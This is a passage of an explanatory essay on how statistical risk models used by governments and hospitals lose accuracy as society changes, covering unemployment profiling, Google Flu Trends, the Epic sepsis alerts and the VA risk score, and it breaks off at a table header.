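# How government AI models go wrong unnoticed when society changes

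## How a model in use loses accuracy without anyone noticing

Governments use statistical models to help decide whom to treat first, inspect, detain or help. Such a model uses what an office knows, such as a claimant's last job, to estimate something it doesn't yet know, such as whether the claimant will still be out of work in six months. Developers build the model from records of earlier cases, using either classical statistics or machine learning, in which software finds the patterns itself. If society changes between the period the records cover and the time of the decisions, more of the model's scores are wrong, but it still produces them at the usual speed and in the usual format. A fall in a deployed model's performance over time is called drift.

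### From old case files to a score

American unemployment insurance is an ordinary example. In 1993 Congress required every state to identify the new claimants most likely to use up, or "exhaust", their benefits, which in most states last up to 26 weeks, and to send them to job-search help. *Unemployment Insurance* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 45 of 53 states and territories used a statistical model to pick out these claimants.

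To build a model that predicts who will exhaust their unemployment benefits, a developer starts with records of past claimants. Each record shows whether the person exhausted the benefits, along with some characteristics (the Department of Labor suggested education, time in the last job, industry, occupation and the unemployment rate). A statistical procedure then finds a weight for each characteristic, so that the weighted totals match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. A last job in a steeply declining industry raises the total, and one in an expanding industry lowers it. When a new claimant files, the software applies the same weights to produce a score. The state ranks claimants by score and calls them in from the top down to a cutoff, called the threshold. Between 2002 and 2006, states called in 15% of the claimants they scored, ranging from 1% in Wyoming to 52% in Washington,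 and those called in had to take part to keep their benefits.

Other offices build models the same way for more serious decisions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists COMPAS, a score that American courts consult on bail and release before trial. It predicts whether a person will be re-arrested within two years or fail to appear in court. The paper also lists a tool that officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use to help decide whether to investigate a family. That tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care or be the subject of several referrals within two years.

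Once a model's weights are in the software, no one has to review them. The Department of Labor warned in 1998 that a model reflects the period in which its developers built it, and recommended reassessing it about every three years. By 2006, 30 states had never changed the variables in models they had launched in the mid-1990s. GAO's *Reemployment Services* (2018) reports that 18 of the 32 states that answered a 2014 questionnaire had not changed the structure of their systems since before 2008. Officials in one state said they had not updated theirs in more than 25 years. Another state had a sophisticated machine-learning system, but its developer left the agency and the remaining staff did not know how to update it, so they replaced it with a simpler one. States left their models unchanged because too few people understood them and limited budgets went to other priorities.

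### What can change between the old data and the new

A little notation makes it possible to say exactly what goes stale. Let x stand for a person's characteristics and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the person exhausts benefits and y = 0 if not. The joint distribution P(x,y) records how often each combination of characteristics and outcome occurs. It splits into two factors:

P(x,y) = P(y|x) · P(x)

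P(x) is how common each set of characteristics is among the people in the data. P(y|x), which a risk model tries to estimate, is how often the outcome occurs among people with a given set of characteristics. Distribution shift is any difference in P(x,y) between the data used to build the model and the data it is applied to.

In an input shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a large factory closes, and many more machinists with twenty years in one job come to the unemployment office. A machinist with that history is still exactly as likely to exhaust benefits as last year. A good model stays reasonably accurate, because its estimate for each kind of person is still right. It does badly if the old files contained too few such machinists to give a reliable estimate for them.

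In a relationship shift, P(y|x) changes. GAO's 2007 report describes how this can happen. A state estimates the weight for an industry while that industry is shedding workers, and keeps using it after employment there has settled down. Someone with the same record now finds work sooner, but the model still gives the old, high score. An essay for policymakers from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, traces several well-known machine learning failures to this pattern, in which a once-reliable signal stops being reliable.

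A base-rate shift is a change in P(y), how common the outcome is. For example, a tax office might use a model to flag returns likely to contain an error. If the office starts sending every taxpayer a checklist before the deadline, and errors of every kind fall by half, the base rate, b, drops from 10% of returns to 5%.

Base-rate shift overlaps with the other two. P(y) is the average of P(y|x) over the people the model assesses, so it changes only if the mix of people changes, the relationship between x and y changes, or both. Researchers often use a narrower definition, reserving "label shift" or "prior probability shift" for a change in P(y) that leaves P(x|y) the same. This definition splits the joint distribution the other way round, as P(x,y) = P(x|y) · P(y). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) presents both forms. The tax example fits the narrower definition because returns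 with errors look the same as before, as do correct returns, but fewer returns have errors. By Bayes' rule, a return with any given characteristics is now less likely to contain an error than the model assumes.

Researchers mostly call input shift "covariate shift" and relationship shift "concept shift" or "concept drift". In *dashi*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) give medical examples: a hospital changes its laboratory testing protocols (input), a disease is more common in winter (base rate), and a new treatment alters the course of an illness (relationship).

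Real changes seldom involve only one type of shift. Texas and Illinois count the time between losing a job and filing a claim, because a late claim suggests that the person has already searched without success. If a state's claims website broke down for three weeks, long delays would become common, which is an input shift. A long delay would also no longer suggest an unsuccessful search, which is a relationship shift. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, notes that pure input shift and pure label shift are popular among researchers partly because they are easy to compute with, and that critics find them insufficient for common tasks.

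An office that has only the characteristics of its recent cases and is still waiting for their outcomes faces a more awkward problem. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) points out that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish input shift from label shift. If the tax office notices fewer suspicious-looking returns this year, taxpayers' circumstances may have changed, with each return still as risky as its score indicates. Alternatively, errors may have fallen across the board, which would make every score too high. Until inspectors have checked some returns, both explanations fit equally well, but the office should leave the scores alone if the first is true and lower them all if the second is.

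### Four measures and a falling base rate

Whether a shift shows up depends on what the office measures.

Ranking ability is how well the scores put cases in order from low to high risk. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how well the stated risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, for example, 10% of the cases given a 10% risk have the outcome. A model can rank well but be badly calibrated, because halving every score changes the stated risks but not their order. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the outcome. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model puts on the right side of the threshold for flagging.

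Precision depends on three numbers: the base rate b, the share of true cases that the model flags (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of other cases that it flags (the false positive rate, FPR). Out of all cases, a share TPR·b are correct flags and a share FPR·(1−b) are false ones, so

precision = TPR·b / (TPR·b + FPR·(1−b))

Accuracy adds the correct flags to the cases the model rightly left alone:

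accuracy = TPR·b + (1−FPR)·(1−b)

The hypothetical tax model has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10%, and it scores 10,000 returns before and after the checklist goes out.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Returns with an error | 1,000 | 500 |
| of which flagged | 600 | 300 |
| Correct returns | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| of which flagged | 900 | 950 |
| All flagged returns | 1,500 | 1,250 |
| Precision | 40% | 24% |
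| Accuracy | 87% | 88.5% |

The share of inspections involving someone who had done nothing wrong rose from 60% before the change to 76% after it. Accuracy also rose, because the model is right about 90% of correct returns and only 60% of faulty ones, and there are now more correct returns. Accuracy is a poor guide here in any case, because an office that flagged nobody would be right about 90% of returns in the first year and 95% in the second, which is more than the model achieved in either year.

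Ranking ability does not change either, because the AUC compares faulty returns with correct ones and does not depend on how many there are of each. But calibration gets worse. Take a return that the model rates at 40%, which is odds of 2:3. The fall in the base rate takes the overall odds of an error from 1:9 to 1:19 (one faulty return for every nineteen correct ones), which multiplies the odds for each return by 9/19. The true risk of that return is now 24%, but the screen still shows 40%. Recalibration, which means adjusting the stated risks to current frequencies without rebuilding the model, would fix this, provided somebody knows that the base rate has halved.

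Something very similar happened to a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospital admission or death within 90 days, which Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*. Between 2016 and 2020, the outcome rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0% and precision from 18.3% to 14.3%. The AUC was stable, and adding up the shares of correct decisions in their results gives an accuracy of 89.87% in both years. Calibration worsened among the patients with the highest scores, for whom doctors most need to make decisions. Patients' characteristics also changed, so the base rate was not the only thing that shifted. Still, putting the 2016 TPR and FPR into the formula with the 2020 base rate gives a precision of about 14.9%, which suggests that the lower base rate alone accounts for most of the fall in precision.

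### Why the office does not find out

Ordinary programming mistakes often trigger an error. If a function receives a word where it needs a number, for example, the program fails to compile or stops with an error message. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) contrasts this with machine-learning systems, which "tend to fail silently". A risk model that receives a complete record in the right format does its arithmetic correctly and returns a number, even when changes in society have made that number inaccurate.

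Illinois found this problem in its unemployment model, which still relied on outdated occupation codes after the standard ones had changed. A check of overall accuracy would have missed it. According to GAO, the model had broadly kept its predictive accuracy, but it no longer targeted some occupations whose members often exhausted their benefits, and it targeted others with no such link.

An office can check incoming data for changes on the day the data arrive, but data change all the time and, as Rabanser and colleagues observe, often harmlessly. Larger changes are also not necessarily more harmful. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the example of a fault that wipes out a whole group of columns and might have little effect, while a short delay in refreshing one other item can do substantial damage.

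The direct way to test a model is to compare its predictions with outcomes. Those outcomes are known after 90 days for the veterans' score, up to 26 weeks for an unemployment score, and two years for COMPAS and the Allegheny tool. Suppose the link between defendants' characteristics and re-arrest changes in January 2027. The first defendants scored after the change complete their two years in January 2029, and by then the court has made two years of decisions using scores based on the old weights. Checking earlier helps only partly. Three months into a 26-week benefit, nobody has exhausted it, so every prediction that someone will exhaust it looks wrong.

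Sometimes the outcome a model predicts is never observed. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that models of events far in the future may have no outcomes to check against. In some fields the decision itself hides the outcome. For example, a defendant in jail cannot be re-arrested on the street.

Even when outcomes are recorded, someone has to compare them with the model's predictions. For its 2018 report, GAO interviewed officials from six states with statistical systems, and four of those states had no process for assessing performance. The Department of Labor gave technical help to states that asked for it, but a state that did not know its model was failing had no reason to ask.

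In many areas of government, mistakes are discovered by the people they affect. A man whose file lists a conviction he never had can use court papers to show the error. But a claimant whose chance of exhausting her benefits is scored at 40% when it should be 24% has no way to show that the score is wrong, because either outcome is compatible with both numbers. The error is visible only across hundreds of cases, and the office holds those records. An unemployed man who needed help but was wrongly given a low score is in an even worse position, because he has no adverse letter to appeal against.

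Wang and colleagues argue that a system that makes decisions this serious should give people an explanation, access to their data and the model's details, and a workable way to correct errors. They examined eight prominent public and private systems and judged that none seemed to do this adequately. In their worst case, a Dutch model for detecting welfare fraud led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, many based on incorrect data, and the government eventually resigned. Pointing to incorrect data did little to help those parents for years, and someone whose data is accurate but whose score is outdated has even less evidence to support a challenge.

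### Drift and original design errors

Drift means that a model does worse than it once did, which excludes systems that were wrong from the start, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme. Robodebt spread welfare recipients' annual income evenly over the year's fortnights and demanded repayment from people who could not rebut the under-reporting this implied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that a Royal Commission found the scheme flawed from the outset.

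Distribution shift can also affect a sound model from its first day of use, if an office imports it from somewhere else. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool, on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, violent re-offending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, and that courts detain too many people as a result. According to the formula, with the TPR and FPR of the tax example, a tenfold drop in the base rate, from 10% to 1%, reduces precision from 40% to under 6%.

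Retraining, which means rebuilding a model on newer data, can fix drift, but it can't fix a scheme whose basic rule is false. That scheme should be withdrawn. It is hard to tell afterwards which problem a model had. A researcher at the Upjohn Institute, an employment research body, told GAO that one state's unemployment model, before its update, had done little better than choosing claimants at random. The model may have started well and become less accurate as the labour market changed, or it may never have worked. Only a result on the same measure from around the time of launch could show which.

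## Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends was a free public service that estimated how much flu was going around from people's Google searches. Google launched it for the United States in November 2008, extended it to 29 countries and closed it in August 2015. Its errors are unusually well documented because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, published the figure the model was built to predict, so anyone could compare the two.

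The outcome in this case is CDC's figure for the percentage of visits to healthcare providers that were for an "influenza-like illness", meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. Every week, a network of nearly 3,000 providers reports how many patients they saw and how many had such an illness. CDC needs one to two weeks to collect and publish the figure, and Google could estimate it in about a day. In Google's *How we help track flu trends* (2008), Lyn Finelli of CDC's influenza division welcomes the tool, saying that an earlier warning lets officials act earlier.

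### How Google matched searches to doctors' reports

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe the method. The team, five people from Google and one from CDC, took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and worked out what share of all searches each one made up, week by week and region by region. They then tested every search separately as a predictor, using the equation

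logit(P) = β0 + β1 · logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, Q is the search query's share of all searches, ε is the error, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). The software chose β0 and β1 to fit the CDC's figures. Across nine regions, it fitted 450 million models.

The team ranked the searches by how closely their predictions tracked CDC's figures in weeks left out of the fitting. They tried combining different numbers of top-ranked searches and got the best results with 45. The finished model was a single equation in which Q was the combined share of those 45 searches. The team fitted it to 1,152 data points, one for each of 128 weeks in each of nine regions, between September 2003 and March 2007.

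The estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC's figures over 42 later weeks that the team had set aside for testing. Ginsberg and colleagues still warned that panic among healthy people or a drug recall could inflate the estimates. They also wrote that the system was "not designed to be a replacement for traditional surveillance networks".

### The missed pandemic of 2009

Two months after the paper came out, a new flu strain, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States. Doctors' reports of flu-like illness jumped at the start of May, but Google's national estimates stayed below the usual baseline all summer. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that the model picked up about 3% of the extra flu visits that doctors reported nationally that spring. In New York City, flu-like illness reached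 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate peaked at 1.4%.

*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) examined how people's searches had changed. Searches for complications of flu, such as pneumonia, had made up 42% of the search volume in the original model. During the pandemic, people searched for these complications much less than expected from the number of flu visits. This was a relationship shift, since the same volume of searches now went with more illness. Many people searched for "swine flu", but the method could not select the phrase because it had no track record in earlier seasons.

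Google launched a revised model in September 2009, fitted partly to data from the first months of the pandemic. It used about 160 search terms, up from about 40, and shared only 11 with the old model. The new model followed the autumn wave closely at the national level. Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and CDC, concluded that both models had "performed well" before and during the pandemic.

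That verdict is based on correlation, which is a poor measure here. In the first wave, the original model's correlation with CDC's figures was only 0.29 after Cook and colleagues excluded two weeks of intense media attention. Olson and colleagues, covering nearly the same months, got an R² (the square of the correlation) of 0.91 for the same model, although it had missed the wave almost entirely. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, not how far apart they are. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) give the example of predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5, which correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

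Cook and colleagues promised to update the model every year, but it then ran unchanged until 2013. *Google Disease Trends*, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, is Google's own account of what went wrong. It explains that staff evaluated the model after each flu season but left it alone because it had been doing well.

### Two years of overestimates

Google's estimates of flu-like illness were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. At the start of January 2012, Google put flu-like illness at 2.86% of doctor visits, and the CDC put it at 1.74%. Google's figure was about 65% too high, but flu was mild that winter, so the gap was only about one percentage point and few people noticed. Flu was much more common a year later, and for the week beginning 13 January 2013, Google's estimate was 10.56% and the CDC's figure was 4.52%.

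Outsiders could spot this error using public data. Winstein (2013), in *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*, plotted the two public series on one chart using data available on 26 January and found a gap of 6.3 points. Correlation again failed to reveal the problem. Olson and colleagues found that the model exaggerated the intensity of that season's epidemic 2.7-fold nationally, even though the R² was 0.90.

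The best-known analysis, *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) by Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, tested whether Google's estimates were more accurate than a forecast based only on CDC figures that were already weeks old, adjusted for the time of year. It also tested a third forecast, which combined those figures with Google's estimates and Google's recent errors. The table shows the mean absolute error of each, which is the average size of the miss in percentage points of doctor visits. The right-hand column comes from a follow-up by the same team, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), and covers the 30 weeks after Google revised the model again in 2013.

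| Forecast | Before the 2013 revision | After the 2013 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 | 0.211 |
| Old CDC figures and time of year | 0.311 | 0.233 |
| Both combined | 0.232 | 0.085 |

Before the revision, the forecast from old CDC data had an error about a third smaller than Google's. Adding Google's estimates to that forecast cut its error by another quarter, so the search data contained useful information. After the revision, Google's estimates were about as accurate as the forecast from old CDC data, and combining the two was again the most accurate. Thirty weeks was too short for the national differences to be statistically significant, but the gain from combining the sources was significant across the regions.

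Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested an even simpler benchmark, the rule that this week's CDC figure will equal last week's. Between March 2007 and August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. This comparison slightly favors the rule, because CDC revises its figures for weeks and the rule used the final versions. With the first published versions, the average error was 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

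### Why errors that repeat are a warning

Lazer and colleagues also found that Google's errors were predictable. If the estimate was too high one week, it was likely to be too high the next, a pattern statisticians call autocorrelation. The size of the error varied with the season. If past errors help predict the next one, the forecast isn't making full use of the available information, and subtracting the expected error can improve it.

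The possible gain is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose each week's error e is a fraction ρ of the previous week's, plus a random part u:

e(t) = ρ · e(t−1) + u(t)

CDC's figures arrive late, so this calculation assumes that the latest known error is two weeks old. If ρ is the correlation between consecutive weeks' errors, that error's correlation with this week's is ρ². Using it to correct this week's estimate removes a share ρ⁴ of the mean squared error, which is 41% if ρ is 0.8 and nothing if ρ is zero.

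Google had the data it needed for this check, but *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014) confirms that the original model used CDC data only in training, not the new figures that came out during the season. An office can run the same check on any model for which outcome data arrive regularly, without knowing why the model is wrong or waiting for an error large enough to make the news.

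### Competing explanations

One explanation is that the model had partly learned to recognise winter. Lazer and colleagues call the original version "part flu detector, part winter detector". With 50 million candidate searches and only 1,152 data points, some searches were bound to match the flu curve by coincidence. This is called overfitting, where a model picks up accidental patterns in its old data that don't hold later. The signs were clear from the start. Of the 55 searches ranked just below the chosen 45, 19 had nothing to do with flu, and their topics included high school basketball, which is played in flu season.

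Overfitting explains the 2009 failure well. CDC supplied no off-season figures, so the developers fitted the model without any summer weeks, and the 42 weeks they used to test it came from another ordinary flu season. Overfitting explains the errors of 2011 to 2013 less well, because the model's estimates were then too high in winter as well, and its training data already included a spring pandemic.

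Google blamed the model's error in the 2012–13 flu season on heavy news coverage, which, according to Copeland and colleagues, led worried people to search for flu even when they were healthy. Google had designed its software to remove spikes in searches that lasted three to seven days, but this surge lasted all season. News coverage could plausibly have had this effect, since Google saw searches for one of the model's terms rise immediately after the *New York Times* published it in 2008.

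The timing is a problem for this account. Lazer and colleagues point out that the estimates had been far too high since 2011, well before the wave of coverage. The 2009 model had also worked during the autumn of the swine flu pandemic, when flu was constantly in the news. Google's chart of errors against news volume supposedly starts in 2004, but its news data seem to begin only in 2010, so the chart leaves out that pandemic.

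The model's age also seems to have mattered, judging by Google's own figures. Copeland and colleagues report that for the week when the live model estimated 10.56%, the same model retrained on data from 2003 to 2012 gave 8.21%. Retraining alone would have removed nearly 40% of the error.

Lazer and colleagues thought that changes to Google's search engine were a more likely cause. Google announced in June 2011 that it was suggesting related searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever". Someone who looked up flu might now click on a suggested search for flu treatments, which would raise the number of flu searches even if no one else was ill. These dates match the start of the overestimates better than the news coverage does. Lazer and colleagues also found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to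 tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. This evidence is circumstantial because they could not check whether the model used those searches.

Google never published the full list of search terms. Researchers could have used it to check when searches for each term became unusually frequent, and whether that coincided with a change to the search engine or a burst of news. Olson and colleagues note that the list's absence made it difficult to identify the cause of the errors or recommend a fix. Google argued that publishing the terms would attract curious searchers and spoil the model, and the *New York Times* episode shows the risk was real. A government with the same worry could give the list to an outside auditor in confidence.

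Lazer and colleagues also found that a published file labelled as the 2009 model's results contained the 2008 model's. They could confirm this only from an old copy of the website in the Internet Archive. They tried to ask Google about a second discrepancy, but the feedback form led to a notice that nobody would reply, and they could not find a contact address for any of the engineers.

For the 2014–15 season, Google finally launched a model that took in CDC's figures as the season progressed. It closed the service in August 2015. Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) gives only one reason for the closure, which is that the company wanted to let specialist institutions build their own models. Google also promised search data to CDC and to research groups at Columbia and Harvard.

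### What the estimates could have added

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that critics judged the tool against a goal it was never meant to meet. Officials making decisions during a flu season have only CDC's initial figures, which are based on incomplete reports and contain errors. Excluding the 2012–13 season, when the tool performed very badly, Google's mean squared error was 2.5 times that of CDC's initial figures, a smaller gap than the headlines implied.

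The study then corrected Google's estimates with a random forest, a standard machine-learning method. The model learned from past data how to combine Google's estimates for the current week and the previous three with CDC's figures for those previous three weeks. This reduced the mean squared error by 44%, from 0.382 to 0.215, again excluding 2012–13. In that season the error fell from 5.75 to 0.62, so a routine correction would have prevented the worst of the failure.

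In their main result, adding the corrected estimates to the official data lowered the mean squared error of flu forecasts one to four weeks ahead from 0.761 to 0.605. Forecasts improved in all five seasons and in nine of the eleven areas tested (the country as a whole and ten regions). Most of the improvement probably came from having one more week of information than the CDC could supply.

Kandula and Shaman also state that the corrected estimates were more accurate than CDC's first published figures, but their tables do not support this. The corrected estimates were more accurate than a one-week-ahead forecast made from CDC data, which had an error of 0.301. CDC's first published figures, which appear six days after the week ends, had an error of 0.143 over a slightly longer set of seasons.

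This reply is compatible with the criticism. Google's estimates were worse than a simple forecast when used alone, but they improved that forecast when combined with official data. Lazer and colleagues had found the same in 2014. The dispute is mostly about whether to call such a tool a failure, which depends on whether anyone was relying on it alone.

### Search-based tracking since then

Researchers who still use search data now mostly combine it with recent flu figures. Santillana and colleagues (2014) proposed a version that chooses its search terms automatically and updates every week as new CDC figures arrive. ARGO, a 2015 model, combined search data with recent flu levels, and later versions added information from neighbouring regions.

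The search data has become harder to use. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025) examines Google Trends, the public tool that most researchers rely on. The tool reports a zero when too few people search for a term, and it draws a fresh random sample of searches each day, so the same request can give different numbers on different days. Google also changed how it collects the data in 2011, 2016 and 2022. At the start of 2024, the number of zeros in the team's dataset rose by 40%, apparently because of another unannounced change.

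Djorno and colleagues found that forecasts of flu hospitalisations were worse with raw search data than with none. After they grouped similar search terms, smoothed out noise and removed long-term trends, the same data improved accuracy by 58% nationally and 24% at state level. A team using the raw data would have discovered the loss of accuracy only by comparing its forecasts with hospital admissions.

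The essay *Bring back Google Flu Trends* concedes that COVID-19 changed how people search for infectious diseases and made robust tracking harder. Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from pandemics*, try to use pandemic search data to improve flu tracking. Illness and anxiety both surge in a pandemic, but not always at the same time, which helps to separate searches by sick people from searches by worried ones. The researchers grouped 42 flu-related searches by how they behaved in the 2009 pandemic, then used the groups to predict ordinary flu seasons from 2010 to 2019. Models built on a selected group were more stable and overfitted less than models that used every term.

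The researchers could not run the equivalent test for COVID-19 after the emergency ended in 2023. Authorities had changed how they collected and reported cases so much that, even with good search data, the researchers no longer had a consistent outcome to predict.

### The count that exposed the error

Every error figure in this case depends on the CDC's weekly count from doctors. Google never intended to replace that count, but Lazer and colleagues criticise a widespread assumption that large new datasets can substitute for traditional ones. By early 2009, a government looking for savings could have reasonably argued for closing the doctors' network, because the model was faster and had matched the network's figures with a correlation of 0.97.

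If the flu surveillance network had closed, the winter of 2012–13 would have gone on record as by far the worst flu season in a decade. Officials deciding where to send vaccine could not have compared Google's estimate of 10.56% with the surveillance figure of 4.52%. Google could not have repaired the model either, because both retraining and the correction that Kandula and Shaman tested need fresh official figures. Places without flu surveillance were already in this position. Stefansen thought the tool could be "incredibly helpful" there, but nobody in those places could have detected an overestimate.

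The CDC's official count also has faults. It covers only people who see a doctor, and it includes illnesses that resemble flu. Cook and colleagues cite evidence that sick people were more willing to see a doctor in the first weeks of the 2009 pandemic than later, which would raise the count even if no more people were ill. But the count is separate from Google's data, so changes to Google's search engine do not affect it.

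Governments can also speed up the official count. New York City collects emergency department records every day, with a delay of about one day. Olson and colleagues found this system as quick as Google Flu Trends and more accurate, and it detected the 2009 pandemic wave that Google missed.

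## Hospital and veterans' risk scores during COVID-19

In the spring of 2020, American hospitals postponed routine operations, many people with other illnesses stayed away, and COVID-19 patients arrived. During this period, a sepsis model from the software company Epic set off so many alerts that nurses at the University of Michigan complained within a month. A study published in August 2025 found that a health risk score the federal government uses to rank more than five million veterans lost over a fifth of its precision over the same period.

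### Sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. The Epic Sepsis Model uses a patient's electronic record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, who headed Michigan's committee on clinical AI, explains in University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan set its alerts to go off at a score of 6. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, 94 out of 100 patients with a score of 6 would not develop sepsis in that time, so nurses at any hospital using this threshold get many false alarms.

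Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected the scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the hospitals' data by the date of their first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day, so 9% of patients triggered an alert. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, so 21% of patients triggered one. Alerts had risen by 43% while the number of patients had fallen by 35%. Two weeks later, there were 1,504 alerts a day.

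Cancelled operations explain part of the rise in the share. If the hospitals had only lost 3,525 patients who would not have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be 14%. The rest of the increase must come from patients who stayed or arrived, who either were sicker or had symptoms that set off false sepsis alerts.

Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported more alerts than they could handle, and the later count supports their reports.

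### Whether the alerts were wrong

Wong and colleagues measured how much extra work the alerts made but not the model's accuracy, so their figures don't show how many of the extra alerts were mistaken.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter published four months before the study of alerts, calls the Michigan alerts "spurious" and says that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be a relationship shift, because a fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection now often came from a virus. Singh co-wrote both papers, but the study treats this explanation only as a possibility. It also reports that more than a quarter of the patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so alerts about those patients may have been right that they were in danger.

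Settling the matter would require comparing the share of alerts followed by sepsis before and after March 2020. The pause was defensible whatever that comparison showed, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections. Even a correct alert could lead staff to respond in the wrong way to a COVID-19 patient, and hospitals had a limited number of nurses to respond.

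The model may also have been poor to begin with. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside evaluations and found an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own tests at three sites. The first version used the same fixed weights at every hospital. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic released a second version in November 2022 that trains on each hospital's own data. Epic told TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that the pooled studies mostly covered its first-generation models. The second version ranks patients better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays and reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, but still finds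 low precision and a heavy load of alerts.

The pandemic did not affect every hospital model this way. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained six models on older records from two German hospitals to predict sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury, then tested them on records up to 2021. They found no surge in alerts during the pandemic and no significant change between years in how well the models ranked patients by risk. Calibration did shift for sepsis and delirium, but there was no significant change in net benefit, which weighs correct alerts against false ones at thresholds a doctor might use. The team, which includes staff of the health software company Dedalus, was testing its own models on past records. Each model was trained on records from the hospital where it was tested, which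 may have helped, although none of the training records included a COVID-19 patient.

The nurses in the American hospitals noticed because the alert threshold was a fixed score, so more alerts went off when more patients scored 6 or higher. If the hospitals had instead flagged the top 9.4% of patients each day, the number of alerts would have fallen from 953 to about 620 as the wards emptied, and the nurses would have had less reason to complain. The complaints also depended on people having to answer the alerts. Software that answered them automatically could have handled 1,504 a day without anyone feeling the strain.

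### The veterans' score

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) flags patients by how their risk scores rank against others'. It uses the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, the model discussed earlier that predicts hospital admission or death within 90 days. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI*, Ravi Parikh, a cancer doctor who co-wrote the study of the score's drift, says thousands of clinicians and managers consult it daily. They use it to choose veterans for extra care and to decide where to put new services.

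*Frailty Trends in an Older Veteran Subpopulation* (Bhalla and Fawcett, 2023) describes how the score works. Each week the software estimates every veteran's risk from age, diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results, vital signs and recent use of care, then converts the estimates into percentile ranks from 0 to 99. A veteran with a score of 90 ranks above about 90% of the others, but the rank alone does not give the level of risk. In the version that predicts hospital admission within a year, a score of 50 means a risk of about 5%, and the top five scores cover risks from 32% to 93%.

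Kolla and colleagues took each veteran's last score of each year from 2016 to 2020 and checked it against the outcomes recorded by the following March. This gave them 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. The version they studied went into use in January 2019, but they applied its weights to all five years of records, so any change comes from the veterans and their care. They treated everyone with a score of 90 or more as flagged, as several VA programmes do.

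They compared 2016 with 2018 to look for slow change before the pandemic, 2019 with 2020 to look for sudden change, and 2016 with 2020 to look for both combined. They found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. The fall in precision described earlier, from 18.3% to 14.3%, came after 2018. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of other veterans whom the model wrongly flagged also rose by about a third of a percentage point. In the 2020 population, that rise meant an estimated 18,288 more false positives.

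VA developers had built the model on 2016 data, so using that as the starting year could make its initial performance look better than it was. That doesn't seem to have happened, because precision was slightly higher in the next two years. The table gives the yearly figures, some of them calculated from the study's published rates. Rounding accounts for the small differences from the headline precision.

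| Scores from December | Flagged | Average predicted risk | Had the outcome | Share of those cases flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
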